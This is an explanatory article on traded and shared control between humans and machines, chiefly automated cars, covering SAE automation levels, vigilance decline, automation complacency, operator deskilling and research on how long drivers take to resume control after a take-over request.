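# Traded control and shared control in human-robot interaction: when handing authority back and forth is safe enough

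## What it means to trade control and to share it

Traded control and shared control are two ways of dividing a task between a person and a machine when either could do it. In traded control they take turns, with one in control at any moment. In shared control both act on the task at once. The terms come from research on undersea robots in the 1970s, and engineers now use them for cars, aircraft, surgical robots, powered wheelchairs and robot arms.

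Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is an example of traded control, in which the driver and the car take turns driving. Once the driver switches it on, the car drives itself on approved German motorways in good weather. German law then allows the driver to turn away from the road and, for example, read emails on the car's display, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. When the system detects adverse conditions, it signals the driver to take back the wheel. A driver who was reading then has to look up, work out what the traffic is doing, and drive. Drive Pilot never spread far. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes this to high cost, weak demand and narrow operating conditions, and predicts that Mercedes will drop the system from the S-Class and EQS this year. But any robot whose operator may look away poses the same problem,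 because the operator may not be ready to take over in time.

### Same task, same time

A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on the same task at different times. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) originally drew this distinction in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) quote it in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*.

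The setting was *supervisory control*, which Ferrell and Sheridan proposed in 1967. A person sets intermediate goals, and a robot achieves some of them independently. Supervisory control describes the person's job over a whole mission, during which the person and the robot may trade or share control of any particular task. For example, an operator on a ship could trade control by letting an undersea arm unscrew a nut on its own, then share control by steering the arm through a tight gap while the computer corrects its path.

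Read loosely, "at the same time" covers many cases, including a driver watching a car steer itself and a pilot whose aircraft would tumble without its computer. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, found that many studies used the term "shared control" without defining it, and proposed a stricter definition. Under their definition, human and robot must interact "congruently", meaning at the same moment, in a perception-action cycle, which is the continuous loop of sensing what is happening and acting on it. The task must also be one that "either the human or the robot could execute individually under ideal circumstances".

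Traded control fails the first condition because a person who leaves the loop and returns later is not acting at the same time as the machine. Advice and warnings do not qualify either, because they help the person perceive but do not act on anything. The last condition rules out machines that do what no human could do unaided. In the remaining cases, the joint action can differ from what either partner would have done alone.

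Shared control in this sense takes two main forms. In *haptic shared control*, the human and the machine both push on the same physical input, such as a steering wheel, and can help or resist each other. In *input blending*, software combines the human's command with the machine's, and the human may not feel the machine's contribution.

Walch, Colley and Weber (2019), in *Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Driving*, sort the field differently. They distinguish control shifts, shared control and cooperation by whether the driving mode changes and how long the driver has to stay involved. They use "cooperation" to mean a short, self-contained exchange in which the driver does not steer or brake. They also hold that the driver and the machine share control after a partial shift, such as when the machine takes over only steering. An early definition by Sheridan similarly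 has the human supervising some variables and directly controlling others. Under the 2018 definition, control of the same car is not shared, because the machine handles one input and the human another. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice, because evidence that "shared control" keeps drivers alert does not show that they stay alert in a car where they only work the pedals.

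### Watching, and being free not to watch

People often use "shared control" for arrangements in which an imperfect machine does the task and a human monitors it, which De Winter and colleagues regard as a misuse of the term. They cite the design researcher Donald Norman for the point that many such arrangements are really traded control. The monitoring may be vital, but the human perceives without acting, and the machine alone closes the control loop. If the human fell asleep, the robot would carry on exactly as before until the first fault, whereas if a driver let go of a wheel that both driver and machine were pushing on, the car could change course at once.

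Traded control gives the operator one of two jobs while the machine is in control. In *monitored traded control*, the operator must watch the machine and step in without being prompted. In *released traded control*, which includes Drive Pilot, the operator may stop watching until the machine signals.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes levels of driving automation that put a boundary in nearly the same place, between Level 2 and Level 3. The current edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) includes short descriptions of these levels, which SAE warns are not the longer definitions. At Level 2, the machine helps with both steering and speed while the driver supervises it constantly and steps in when necessary. At Level 3, the machine drives within set conditions, and a person has to take over only after "an alert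 or evident vehicle malfunction". Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces a table of roles that makes the difference in duty plainer. A Level 2 driver has to perform the entire driving task immediately whenever the situation requires it, whereas a Level 3 driver becomes a "fallback-ready user" once the system is on.

The match with monitored and released control is inexact, partly because a Level 3 driver still has some responsibilities. The driver may read but can hardly sleep, because the 2021 definition assumes a person receptive to requests to intervene and to failures in other parts of the vehicle, such as a broken suspension part that pulls the car to one side. FAME's *Level 3* (2025) reproduces this definition in a European glossary of automated mobility.

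The levels also describe the role that the design assigns to a person, even if the person does something else. SAE International points out that a driver who neglects to watch the road while a support system is on still has the role of driver. Someone who reads emails in a Level 2 car is therefore still in monitored traded control, but is failing to monitor. The driver is still responsible for watching the road, and the car's designers have not committed to alerting the driver when it is time to take over.

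The SAE levels do not separate traded control from shared control. A Level 2 car uses monitored traded control when the machine steers alone, as in the hands-free motorway systems that S&P Global describes. UN Regulation 171 permits these systems provided that the car constantly monitors the driver. A car may also be Level 2 when steering is shared, with the driver still steering while the machine adds its own force to the wheel.

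Released control lets the operator safely do something else, while monitored control does not. Abbink and colleagues mostly argue for shared control, but they accept that trading control may be the better choice under two conditions. The operator must get enough time to return and respond adequately, and the machine must accurately identify every situation that needs a human and announce it in time. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the second is easy to overlook.

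### Systems that are hard to place

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. Abbink and colleagues class it as traded control of speed, because the driver's foot comes off the pedal and the machine takes over car-following. It still feels like assistance because the driver is steering. They contrast it with a haptic gas pedal, which can use the same sensors but shares control of speed with the driver. The pedal pushes back against the foot as the gap closes, and the driver's foot and the pedal's motor together determine how hard the car accelerates.

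Lane-keeping torque is harder to classify. De Winter and colleagues count the torque that hands-on lane-keeping assistance applies to a steering wheel as a basic form of haptic shared control, already on the market. SAE leaves lane-keeping assistance out of its levels because it intervenes only momentarily in potentially hazardous situations. These positions are compatible. SAE classifies who performs the driving task on a sustained basis, and a nudge at the lane marking does not change that, even though the driver and the system both act on the wheel during the nudge. A system that pushes continuously shares control continuously. If the driver's hands come off the wheel while the torque keeps the car in its lane, the machine has control of the steering, and shared control has become traded control even though nobody pressed a button to hand it over.

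*Automatic emergency braking* is traded control in reverse. The machine takes the brakes from the human by itself, overriding the human's current input if necessary, which shows that control can pass in either direction and without the consent of the party losing it. SAE excludes emergency braking from its automation levels, as it does lane-keeping assistance, because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role.

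A warning, such as the beep of a parking sensor, gives the driver better information but leaves them in manual control, so it involves neither trading nor sharing. A signal to take over is also a warning, but it comes from a machine that is driving and is one step in a trade.

Some military aircraft have marginal or even negative aerodynamic stability, which means that a small disturbance tends to grow if nothing corrects it. A computer makes rapid corrections while the pilot flies. Both are active at once, but de Winter and colleagues do not call this shared control, because the pilot and computer are not doing the same task. The pilot could not do the computer's part alone, and if the computer fails, the aircraft cannot fly. The computer's part cannot be traded either, because no one could take it over. The boundary is not entirely clear, since Abbink and colleagues accept exoskeletons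 and robotic prostheses as candidates for shared control, although these also take people past their physical limits.

Robot arms raise the problem of vocabulary again. Suppose that a user steers an arm towards a cup with a joystick, and that the software, once it is confident which object the user wants, completes the grasp alone. Oh, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Gradient Shared Control*, note that researchers call this traded control when the robot executes a whole sub-task over a run of time steps, yet they list it as one paradigm within shared control. Their reason is mathematical. In simple blending, the command that reaches the motors is

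u = α · u_robot + (1 − α) · u_human

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the robot's weight. If α can only jump between 0 and 1, the blend becomes a switch. The formula puts trading and sharing on one scale, which is convenient for a programmer and hides what matters to the operator. While α is 1 the user's hand has no effect, and for that stretch the user is a spectator.

Some systems choose whose command to follow at every instant, for example replacing the user's command only when it would lead to an unsafe state. Strictly speaking, this is traded control, because only one command gets through at a time. But the user never stops steering, so findings about people who return from other activities have little bearing on it.

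Surgical robots show the difference more clearly. The ROBODOC system uses monitored traded control. It mills bone for a joint replacement by itself, following the surgeon's plan, while the surgeon monitors it and can abort. The RIO system uses haptic shared control. The surgeon moves the cutting arm by hand and feels resistance only when the tool begins to leave the planned region. Abbink and colleagues describe both as clinical systems, so the kind of job evidently does not determine which type of control engineers build.

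### Several inputs, and what makes control switch

A task usually has more than one input, so one machine can combine manual, shared and traded control. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver with a haptic steering wheel. With no other help, steering is shared and speed is manual. If the driver switches on adaptive cruise control, steering is shared and speed is traded. With a haptic gas pedal instead, both are shared. Calling the car with cruise control simply "shared" or "traded" describes only one of its inputs, so it is safer to name the input.

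Traded control also varies in what sets off the switch:

- The operator can trigger it, typically with a button.
- The machine can trigger it, as emergency braking does when a collision is close, or as Drive Pilot does when it calls the driver back.
- The place or the phase of the task can trigger it, for example when an automated vehicle changes mode at a certain point on the map.
- The operator's state can trigger it. A car might return to manual driving when its sensors indicate that the driver is distracted.

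Handing the car to a driver because they are distracted, as in that last example, can make sense in monitored traded control, though it sounds perverse. The driver should have been watching anyway, and a prompt may restore their attention. In released traded control, the driver is allowed to be distracted, so an abrupt switch for that reason would defeat the purpose.

It also matters whether a handover can be predicted. Walch and colleagues report a scheme that separates scheduled handovers from unscheduled ones, and emergencies from non-emergencies. A motorway exit on the planned route is known many minutes ahead, while an object falling from a lorry can't be predicted that early. A machine that handles scheduled handovers well may therefore handle unscheduled ones badly.

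### The vocabulary of a handover

In one example, a car in released traded control is travelling within its *operating domain*, the conditions of place, speed, weather and task in which its designers meant it to work alone. The driver is reading and is *out of the loop*, neither acting on the task nor following its state. The driver has therefore lost most *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what matters in the scene, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. On a street, a driver with situation awareness notices that the front wheels of a parked car are turned outwards, realises that the car may pull out, and is ready to brake.

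When heavy rain sets in ahead, a self-driving car may issue a *take-over request*, the signal that the operator must resume control. The *take-over time* runs from this signal to the operator's first deliberate control action, such as turning the wheel. The *time required* is longer because a safe recovery takes more than a first action. It covers noticing the request, understanding the situation, acting, and bringing the robot under stable control. The *time budget* runs from the request until the robot can no longer cope. The *time margin* is the time budget minus the time required, and if it is negative, the handover comes too late.

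If the driver does not respond, safety depends on the *fallback*, which is what the machine does by itself to reach a safer state, such as slowing to a stop. SAE International (2016) uses the term more broadly to include a response by either the user or the machine, so a person can also be "fallback-ready". According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the 2021 revision clarified that a Level 3 car might perform some of the fallback automatically. At Level 4, a human does not need to drive to mitigate risk.

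All of this assumes that the machine detects its own difficulty. In a *silent failure* it does not, so it sends no request for the operator to take over. If a car's camera mistakes a pale trailer for sky, for example, the car may drive on with no sign of trouble. An operator in monitored traded control has been told to watch for such failures, and an operator in shared control may feel the machine pull the wrong way. The released operator has no cue to look up, and may be reading because the arrangement permits it.

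## What happens to attention and skill when the operator stops watching

The argument for released traded control is that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, so telling them to watch it may add little safety. If their attention will drift anyway, it seems better to tell them when they don't need to watch and have them respond only to take-over requests.

The evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. Many experiments show that people watch badly, but they still catch a good share of failures, and releasing the operator from watching loses that benefit. An operator who has stopped watching also loses track of the situation and, over months or years, may lose skill.

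### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of long watches. In one task, observers watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double steps. Observers missed more signals as the watch went on, with a clear decline in detection after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a problem for monitored traded control because it relies on such an instruction.

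Psychologists still disagree about the cause (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, *Advances in vigilance research*). One explanation is that the observer's *sensitivity* falls. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average impressions made by signals and non-signals, divided by the spread of those impressions. A lower d′ means that the observer confuses the two more often. Another explanation is that the observer wants to be surer before reporting anything, so both correct reports and false alarms become rarer. Klein and Feltmate suggest a simpler explanation, that the observer stops attending to the display for a while, which can look like a mixture of the other two in the data. The causes may also operate together. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025), people tracked a target in a driving-type task while detecting other targets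 for about 12 minutes. The results supported explanations based on overload, underload and the feeling that attention would be better spent elsewhere.

The cause matters to a designer because the remedies differ. A reminder to look at the road may help a driver whose eyes have wandered, but it does little for one who is watching the road but has become slow to act.

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested for the same decline in cars. Participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful. In a follow-up experiment, drivers' ability to react to hazards fell by up to 21% after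 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019). *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024), by the same team, found a steeper decline with automation than with manual driving.

Other driving research gives a weaker result. *Mind the road* (2025), a simulator study, found no overall effect of time or driving mode on how fast drivers responded to hazards. Responses slowed slightly over time with partial automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks used to study vigilance in driving. A road has much more to look at than a dial, so attention may decline more slowly in a real car than it did in Mackworth's experiments. Someone who supervises a slow robot on a monitor may be more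 like Mackworth's observers.

Airline pilots are a harder test because they are trained and practised monitors. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator. While a second pilot flew, they had to monitor the flight and call out altitudes as the aircraft descended. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%.

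The pilots did not miss more callouts as time went on, although each flight segment lasted only about 16.5 minutes. Distraction explained more of the misses, as pilots made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring but 42% when they were also talking or operating equipment. The experimenters also asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and 36% of the answers had nothing to do with the flight.

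With the automation at its highest setting, participants reported unrelated thoughts in 41% of their answers in the monitoring role and 21% in the flying role, even though both pilots were in effect watching the automation. A driver supervising a Level 2 car has nobody else in charge and may resemble the pilot flying. The 41% figure may therefore overstate how often a lone driver's mind would wander, but even 21% is a lot for someone who is the only safeguard.

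In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for humans, even in theory. Safety does not require perfect attention, though, and the choice between monitored and released control should depend on how many failures a person catches by watching.

### What a duty to watch is worth

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers on a test track supervised a Volvo that followed a lead car almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The lead car then swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object about three seconds ahead, either a filled rubbish bag or an inflatable car. For 76 of the drivers, the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of them (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it.

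Most of these crashes happened because drivers had wrong expectations of what the car would do, not because they monitored poorly. In a first experiment without reminders, more than a third of 30 drivers looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The 76 drivers, however, got reminders whenever they looked away too long or too often, which largely kept their eyes on the road. Sixty of them were also told in training about obstacles the car would not detect. Half of these 60 had to keep their hands on the wheel as well, and 9 of those 30 still crashed. Several drivers said afterwards that they had trusted the car to brake or steer by itself.

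Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the recordings of the same 76 drivers. Those who crashed were generally later at every stage, from first showing surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. All of them had reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded.

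All the participants worked for Volvo, and they drove on a closed track with test staff in the car. Drivers on a real road might take an obstacle more seriously, but they might also watch the road less with nobody observing them from the back seat.

Still, 72% of the drivers avoided the object, so a duty to watch gives more than a little protection. A released driver who was reading would have had no reason to look up, because the car issued no take-over request. If every such driver hit the object, release would multiply collisions with undetected obstacles by 100/28, or about 3.6. To be as safe as the supervised car in this respect, the released car could miss such obstacles only about 28% as often. That figure comes from one staged event and is no guide to the rate on ordinary roads. But a designer who releases the operator loses a person who catches some of the obstacles the machine misses,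 so the machine has to detect more of them itself.

Watching helps less when a failure leaves hardly any time to act. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) describes a simulator test in which a Level 2 system reached its limits in a bend. None of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane. Better driver behavior would not have solved that problem. Yet people tend to blame the driver in such cases, as the title of *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) indicates. This gives some support to the call for honesty in the argument for release. A manufacturer that tells drivers to supervise constantly, while knowing that many cannot do it well enough, leaves them responsible for failures they had little chance of preventing.

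### Why better automation can make a failure worse

The Volvo drivers had good reason to trust the car, which had driven almost without error for half an hour. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called such problems "ironies of automation". One such irony, according to Victor and colleagues, is that the better the automation, the less attention drivers pay to the traffic and the system, and the less capable they are of taking over.

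Radlmayr and colleagues (2018), as described by de Winter and colleagues, varied how reliable the automation was before a critical event. Drivers braked later when the automation had worked every time than when it had worked half the time, perhaps because they expected it to deal with the event. One failure may not be enough to correct this expectation. Sixteen of the Volvo drivers had experienced the car drifting into the next lane 15 minutes before they met the rubbish bag. Six of them did not intervene in the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag.

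Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies from process control, supervisory control and aviation in a 2014 meta-analysis. Automating more of the job improved performance while everything was working, but when something went wrong, operators with more automation were less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering.

A more reliable machine can still be safer overall, even if its operator pays less attention. If a machine fails 100 times a year and its operator misses 10% of the failures, ten get through. Suppose engineers improve the machine so that it fails only 10 times a year, but the operator relaxes and misses half of the failures. Each failure is now more likely to get through, but only five do so in a year. The improvement would make the system less safe only if the operator's miss rate rose by a larger factor than the failure rate fell.

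Under released traded control, the operator's chance of catching a silent failure is already close to zero, so making the machine more reliable can hardly reduce it. But a more reliable machine calls the operator less often, which gives them less practice at taking over.

### Attention for other work, and for other robots

The argument for release also claims that operators who are genuinely free to look away will use that freedom well and respond when called. Casner and Schooler's pilots provide some indirect evidence. Altitude callouts came with few breaks during the arrival phase, but during the later approach phase pilots often had to wait for air traffic control to assign the next altitude, which gave them real breaks from the callout task. Of their 38 reports of unrelated thoughts, 32 came during these breaks. Apparently, people can save much of their daydreaming for times when they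 know nothing is due.

But the breaks did not make the pilots better monitors overall. When the counts are added up for each phase, the pilots made 33 of 46 callouts on the approach (72%) and 71 of 93 on the arrival (76%). They also had to notice for themselves when a callout was due, whereas a released operator gets a signal, which should be easier. Mackworth's telephone call, which restored his observers' performance, suggests that an interruption can make a drowsy person alert again. But an alert operator may still not know what the robot has been doing, and how long it takes to find out has to be measured.

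A Level 3 driver must respond to evident vehicle failures as well as to calls to take over. For an operator in a control room, the equivalent might be a robot that has obviously tipped over.

When one person serves several robots, release brings a gain that no amount of diligent monitoring can match. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without the operator's attention. *Interaction time* is how long the operator must then spend on it before leaving it alone again. The largest number of robots that one operator can serve is

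number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The formula follows from the robot's working cycle. One cycle lasts for the neglect time plus the interaction time, and the operator is busy with that robot only during the interaction time. Dividing the cycle by the interaction time therefore gives the number of robots one operator can handle.

Suppose a delivery robot can travel alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. The formula gives 120/30 + 1 = 5 robots. In each 150-second cycle, the operator helps five robots for 30 seconds each and has no time left. With monitored traded control, the operator can never leave the robot, so the neglect time is zero and the formula gives one robot.

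The gain shrinks quickly if a robot has to wait for help. Suppose the robot waits 30 seconds at each call while the operator looks at the camera images and works out where the robot is. Each call now takes 60 seconds of the operator's time, and the number of robots falls to 120/60 + 1 = 3. An operator who has not been following a robot needs this extra time, so part of the time saved by releasing control is spent regaining awareness of the robot's situation.

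Even three is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that calls come one after another. In practice two robots will sometimes call together, and one will have to wait longer. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot that can stop on the pavement, but not for a vehicle moving at speed, unless it has a safe fallback. Giving an operator fewer robots than the limit leaves some slack. With four robots instead of five in the original example, the operator is busy for 120 of every 150 seconds.

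### What the operator loses

De Winter and colleagues connect six pitfalls of automation with traded control: loss of situation and mode awareness, loss of skill (*deskilling*), unbalanced workload, behavioural adaptation, misuse and disuse. These pitfalls affect operators who must watch and operators who may look away to different degrees.

**Situation and mode awareness.** Pipkorn and colleagues, citing Endsley and Kiris (1995), link automation to reduced situation awareness. In monitored traded control, this loss is a lapse that a good monitor can partly avoid, whereas in released traded control it is a consequence of the design.

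Automation can improve the awareness of a person who keeps watching. De Winter and colleagues point to several studies in which drivers of automated cars had better situation awareness than manual drivers when they were motivated or given an incentive to stay attentive. Not having to steer probably leaves drivers more capacity for looking and thinking. They benefit only if they keep monitoring, and an ordinary commuter may no longer be motivated to do so after a month.

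Looking further ahead also does not guarantee better steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers but steered less stably when they had to take over to avoid an obstacle. In manual driving, the eyes continually guide the hands, and automatic steering interrupts that connection.

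*Mode awareness* is knowing which of its functions a machine is carrying out. An operator who loses it may take an action that would be right in a different mode. Such mode errors become more likely as the number of modes grows and when the machine changes mode by itself. They are especially dangerous in a robot that offers both monitored and released control. A driver who thinks the car is in released control, when it has dropped back to monitored control, will stop watching when watching is required.

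**Deskilling.** Neither the watching operator nor the released operator practises the task, so both may get worse at it. In 1958 Ammons and colleagues trained 300 people to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off course. Half practised for one hour and half for eight, and they returned after intervals of a day to two years. De Winter and colleagues combined the results for those away for one or two years. These people started below the level they had reached at the end of training, and took about 15 minutes to recover.

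A fifteen-minute refresher course is short, but a driver who must steer within seconds has no time for one. People also retain tracking skills well but forget step-by-step procedures more readily, so a robot operator may lose the restart sequence for a jammed arm before forgetting how to move it.

There is much less evidence of deskilling from actual automation. In one simulator study, short-haul pilots, who land more often, had better manual skills than long-haul pilots, but the two groups flew different aircraft. A proper test would compare operators who keep using the automation with operators who agree to go without it for a long time, which is hard to arrange. The US Federal Aviation Administration nevertheless advised airlines in 2017 to encourage manual flying when conditions allow, and the same precaution seems sensible for robot operators who are rarely called on.

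An operator who no longer has to watch the automation has an unbalanced workload, which is light until the call to take over and then arrives all at once. A driver who must keep watching carries the burden throughout the drive, as the stress ratings of Greenlee's participants show. In a plant with many alarms, even a minor incident can require dozens or hundreds of actions, which the operator may have to perform while still trying to understand what has happened. People's performance usually declines gradually as a task becomes harder. In the 1950s, for example, telephone switchboard operators still connected most calls at busy times, while automatic exchanges sometimes broke down completely. When automation stops abruptly at its limits, the operator gets no such gradual change.

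**Behavioural adaptation.** Operators may use a safety improvement to get something else they want, such as speed. Ships began to travel faster when shipowners fitted radar in the mid-twentieth century, and drivers in a simulator chose higher speeds with adaptive cruise control than without it. Both forms of traded control can cause this. Under released control, operators might take on a more absorbing side task, or a supervisor might assign them more robots than the formula allows.

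**Misuse** means relying on automation more than its abilities justify, and it is mainly a problem of monitoring. *Preface to the Special Issue* describes the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the backup driver, whose job was to monitor, was watching television on her phone. In a car designed to release the driver from monitoring, watching television could have been permitted, and the fault would then have been the machine's failure to call her back to drive. Release makes some misuse legitimate if the machine is good enough, but it does not excuse a driver who falls asleep or uses the system outside its operating domain.

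**Disuse.** Some operators stop using automation that would help them. A Tesla driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) stopped using the system for about a month after it braked hard on a motorway in perfect weather for no apparent reason. In released traded control, unnecessary take-over requests could have a similar effect. Engineers can give the operator more time to respond by lowering the warning threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. An operator who has put down a book for several false alarms may respond more slowly to the next request or turn the system off.

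## How long people take to resume control, and how well they do it

When a self-driving car signals its driver to take over, the driver usually brakes or steers within two or three seconds. When there is no deadline, some drivers take more than 20 seconds, and the steering may stay unsteady for half a minute after the first action. Researchers most often measure the first action, so they know more about how soon drivers act than about how well drivers perform afterwards.

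### From the signal to steady control

A driver who has been reading goes through six steps:

1. They notice the request and look up at the road.
2. They scan the scene and work out what is happening.
3. They choose an action, such as braking or changing lanes.
4. They return their hands and feet to the controls.
5. They carry out the action.
6. They bring the car back under steady control.

Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues group the first five steps into four stages in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*. According to van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, the mental work of looking and deciding runs in parallel with the physical work of getting back to the controls. If both start once the driver notices the request, the earliest well-considered action comes at

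time to notice + the longer of (time to understand and choose, time to return hands and feet)

Suppose a driver needs 0.5 seconds to notice, then 2 seconds to understand and choose. Getting their hands on the wheel takes 1.5 seconds, and they do this while deciding. They can act after 2.5 seconds, because their hands are ready before they have decided. If they have to put down a laptop first, so that getting their hands on the wheel takes 3 seconds, they can act only after 3.5 seconds, and deciding faster would not help.

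Drivers can also act before they understand the scene. Experimenters usually record the first action when an input crosses a threshold, such as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver who brakes hard because they can't think what else to do crosses this threshold, and so does one who has checked the mirrors and chosen a gap.

An experiment by Stanton and colleagues measured the speed of drivers' first reactions separately from the quality of their decisions. Twenty-five drivers played a game on a tablet in a simulator while their automated car closed in on a slow vehicle. Twelve seconds before a collision, the seat vibrated to tell them to take over. Depending on the traffic behind, the right response was either to change lanes or to brake. In some drives, a display over the road scene highlighted the slow vehicle, marked whether the next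 lane was free, or showed an arrow for the recommended action. None of these displays significantly changed how soon drivers first reacted, but marking the lane or showing the arrow led to more correct decisions, a benefit that measuring only take-over time would not have revealed.

### What 129 studies found

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average take-over times, one for each experimental condition, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation of these averages, 1.45 seconds, measures variation between conditions, so it understates how much people differ. Individual drivers' times also tended to vary more in conditions with slower averages (a correlation of 0.82).

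Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of cause and effect:

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long rather than short time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free, rather than no task | +0.29 s |
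| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Second take-over rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, rather than a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration rest on five or fewer studies each.

A handheld device slows drivers far more than a hands-free visual task, which is consistent with the idea that hand movement can limit how quickly they take over. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. They recommend forbidding handheld tasks where take-overs can be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead. The same advice seems sensible for a robot operator who fills in reports on a tablet between calls, if the robot's controls are within reach.

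To estimate several effects at once, Zhang and colleagues fitted a model of the form

ln(T) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where T is the average take-over time and each x is 1 if a condition applies and 0 if it does not. Because the model adds logarithms, its effects multiply. In an urgent situation with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other road users to consider, the model predicts 2.15 seconds for a Level 3 driver. A handheld device multiplies this by 1.26, and other road users multiply it by 1.20. Together they raise it to 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds.

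With the other variables in the model held constant, a Level 2 driver would take 1.62 seconds. Not having to monitor therefore seems to delay the driver's first action by about half a second, although Level 2 and Level 3 experiments may also differ in ways the model doesn't include.

Practice makes many published averages look better than they should. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of them had already taken over at least once that day. A driver who has not had to take over for months lacks that practice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparing and training drivers may do more good than inventing new kinds of warning signal.

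### Why people act sooner when they have less time

In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) varied the time budget. In a motion simulator, 32 BMW employees worked on a visual task while the car drove itself at up to 120 km/h. The experimenters told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless it called them. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed a crash in their lane, just as the take-over request sounded. Half of the drivers had 5 seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had 7. A separate group drove the route manually and got no warning.

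Drivers given 5 seconds to take over first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, compared with 3.10 seconds for those given 7. They also steered sooner, after 2.27 rather than 3.65 seconds. But they took over less well, braking more and checking their mirrors and blind spot less, and three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers given 7 seconds spent about half of the extra time before acting and half on the manoeuvre.

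Even with 7 seconds, the take-over drivers did worse than the manual drivers. Their peak acceleration, a measure of how violently the car braked or swerved, averaged 5.67 m/s², compared with 1.78 m/s² for manual drivers in the same situation and 2.89 m/s² for manual drivers with only 5 seconds. Few drivers in either take-over group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, which did no harm because the experimenters had left the next lane empty. The groups were small, with 28 take-over drivers and 13 manual drivers in the analysis, and the difference in acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not statistically significant.

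The same pattern appears across experiments. Zhang and colleagues report the average take-over times that an earlier review of 25 studies found for the most common time budgets:

| Time budget | Average take-over time | Time left after the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers partly choose how quickly they take over. Zhang and colleagues distinguish being able to intervene quickly from being motivated to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel, steps that a driver under pressure skips. These steps lengthen the take-over time and probably improve the take-over.

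Average take-over times add to the effect because they exclude drivers who never take over. Suppose nine drivers each respond in 2 seconds and a tenth needs 8. With a 10-second budget, the average is 2.6 seconds. With a 5-second budget, the tenth driver crashes before responding and the average falls to 2 seconds, so drivers appear faster under the more dangerous design.

An average take-over time therefore partly reflects how much time the experimenters allowed. Drivers given 5 seconds may respond in 2 even if they need longer, and a safety margin based on these times has to allow for that. Times from urgent take-overs are also a poor guide for a robot arm that can hold still while it waits, because its operator has no collision to avoid.

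### When drivers set their own pace

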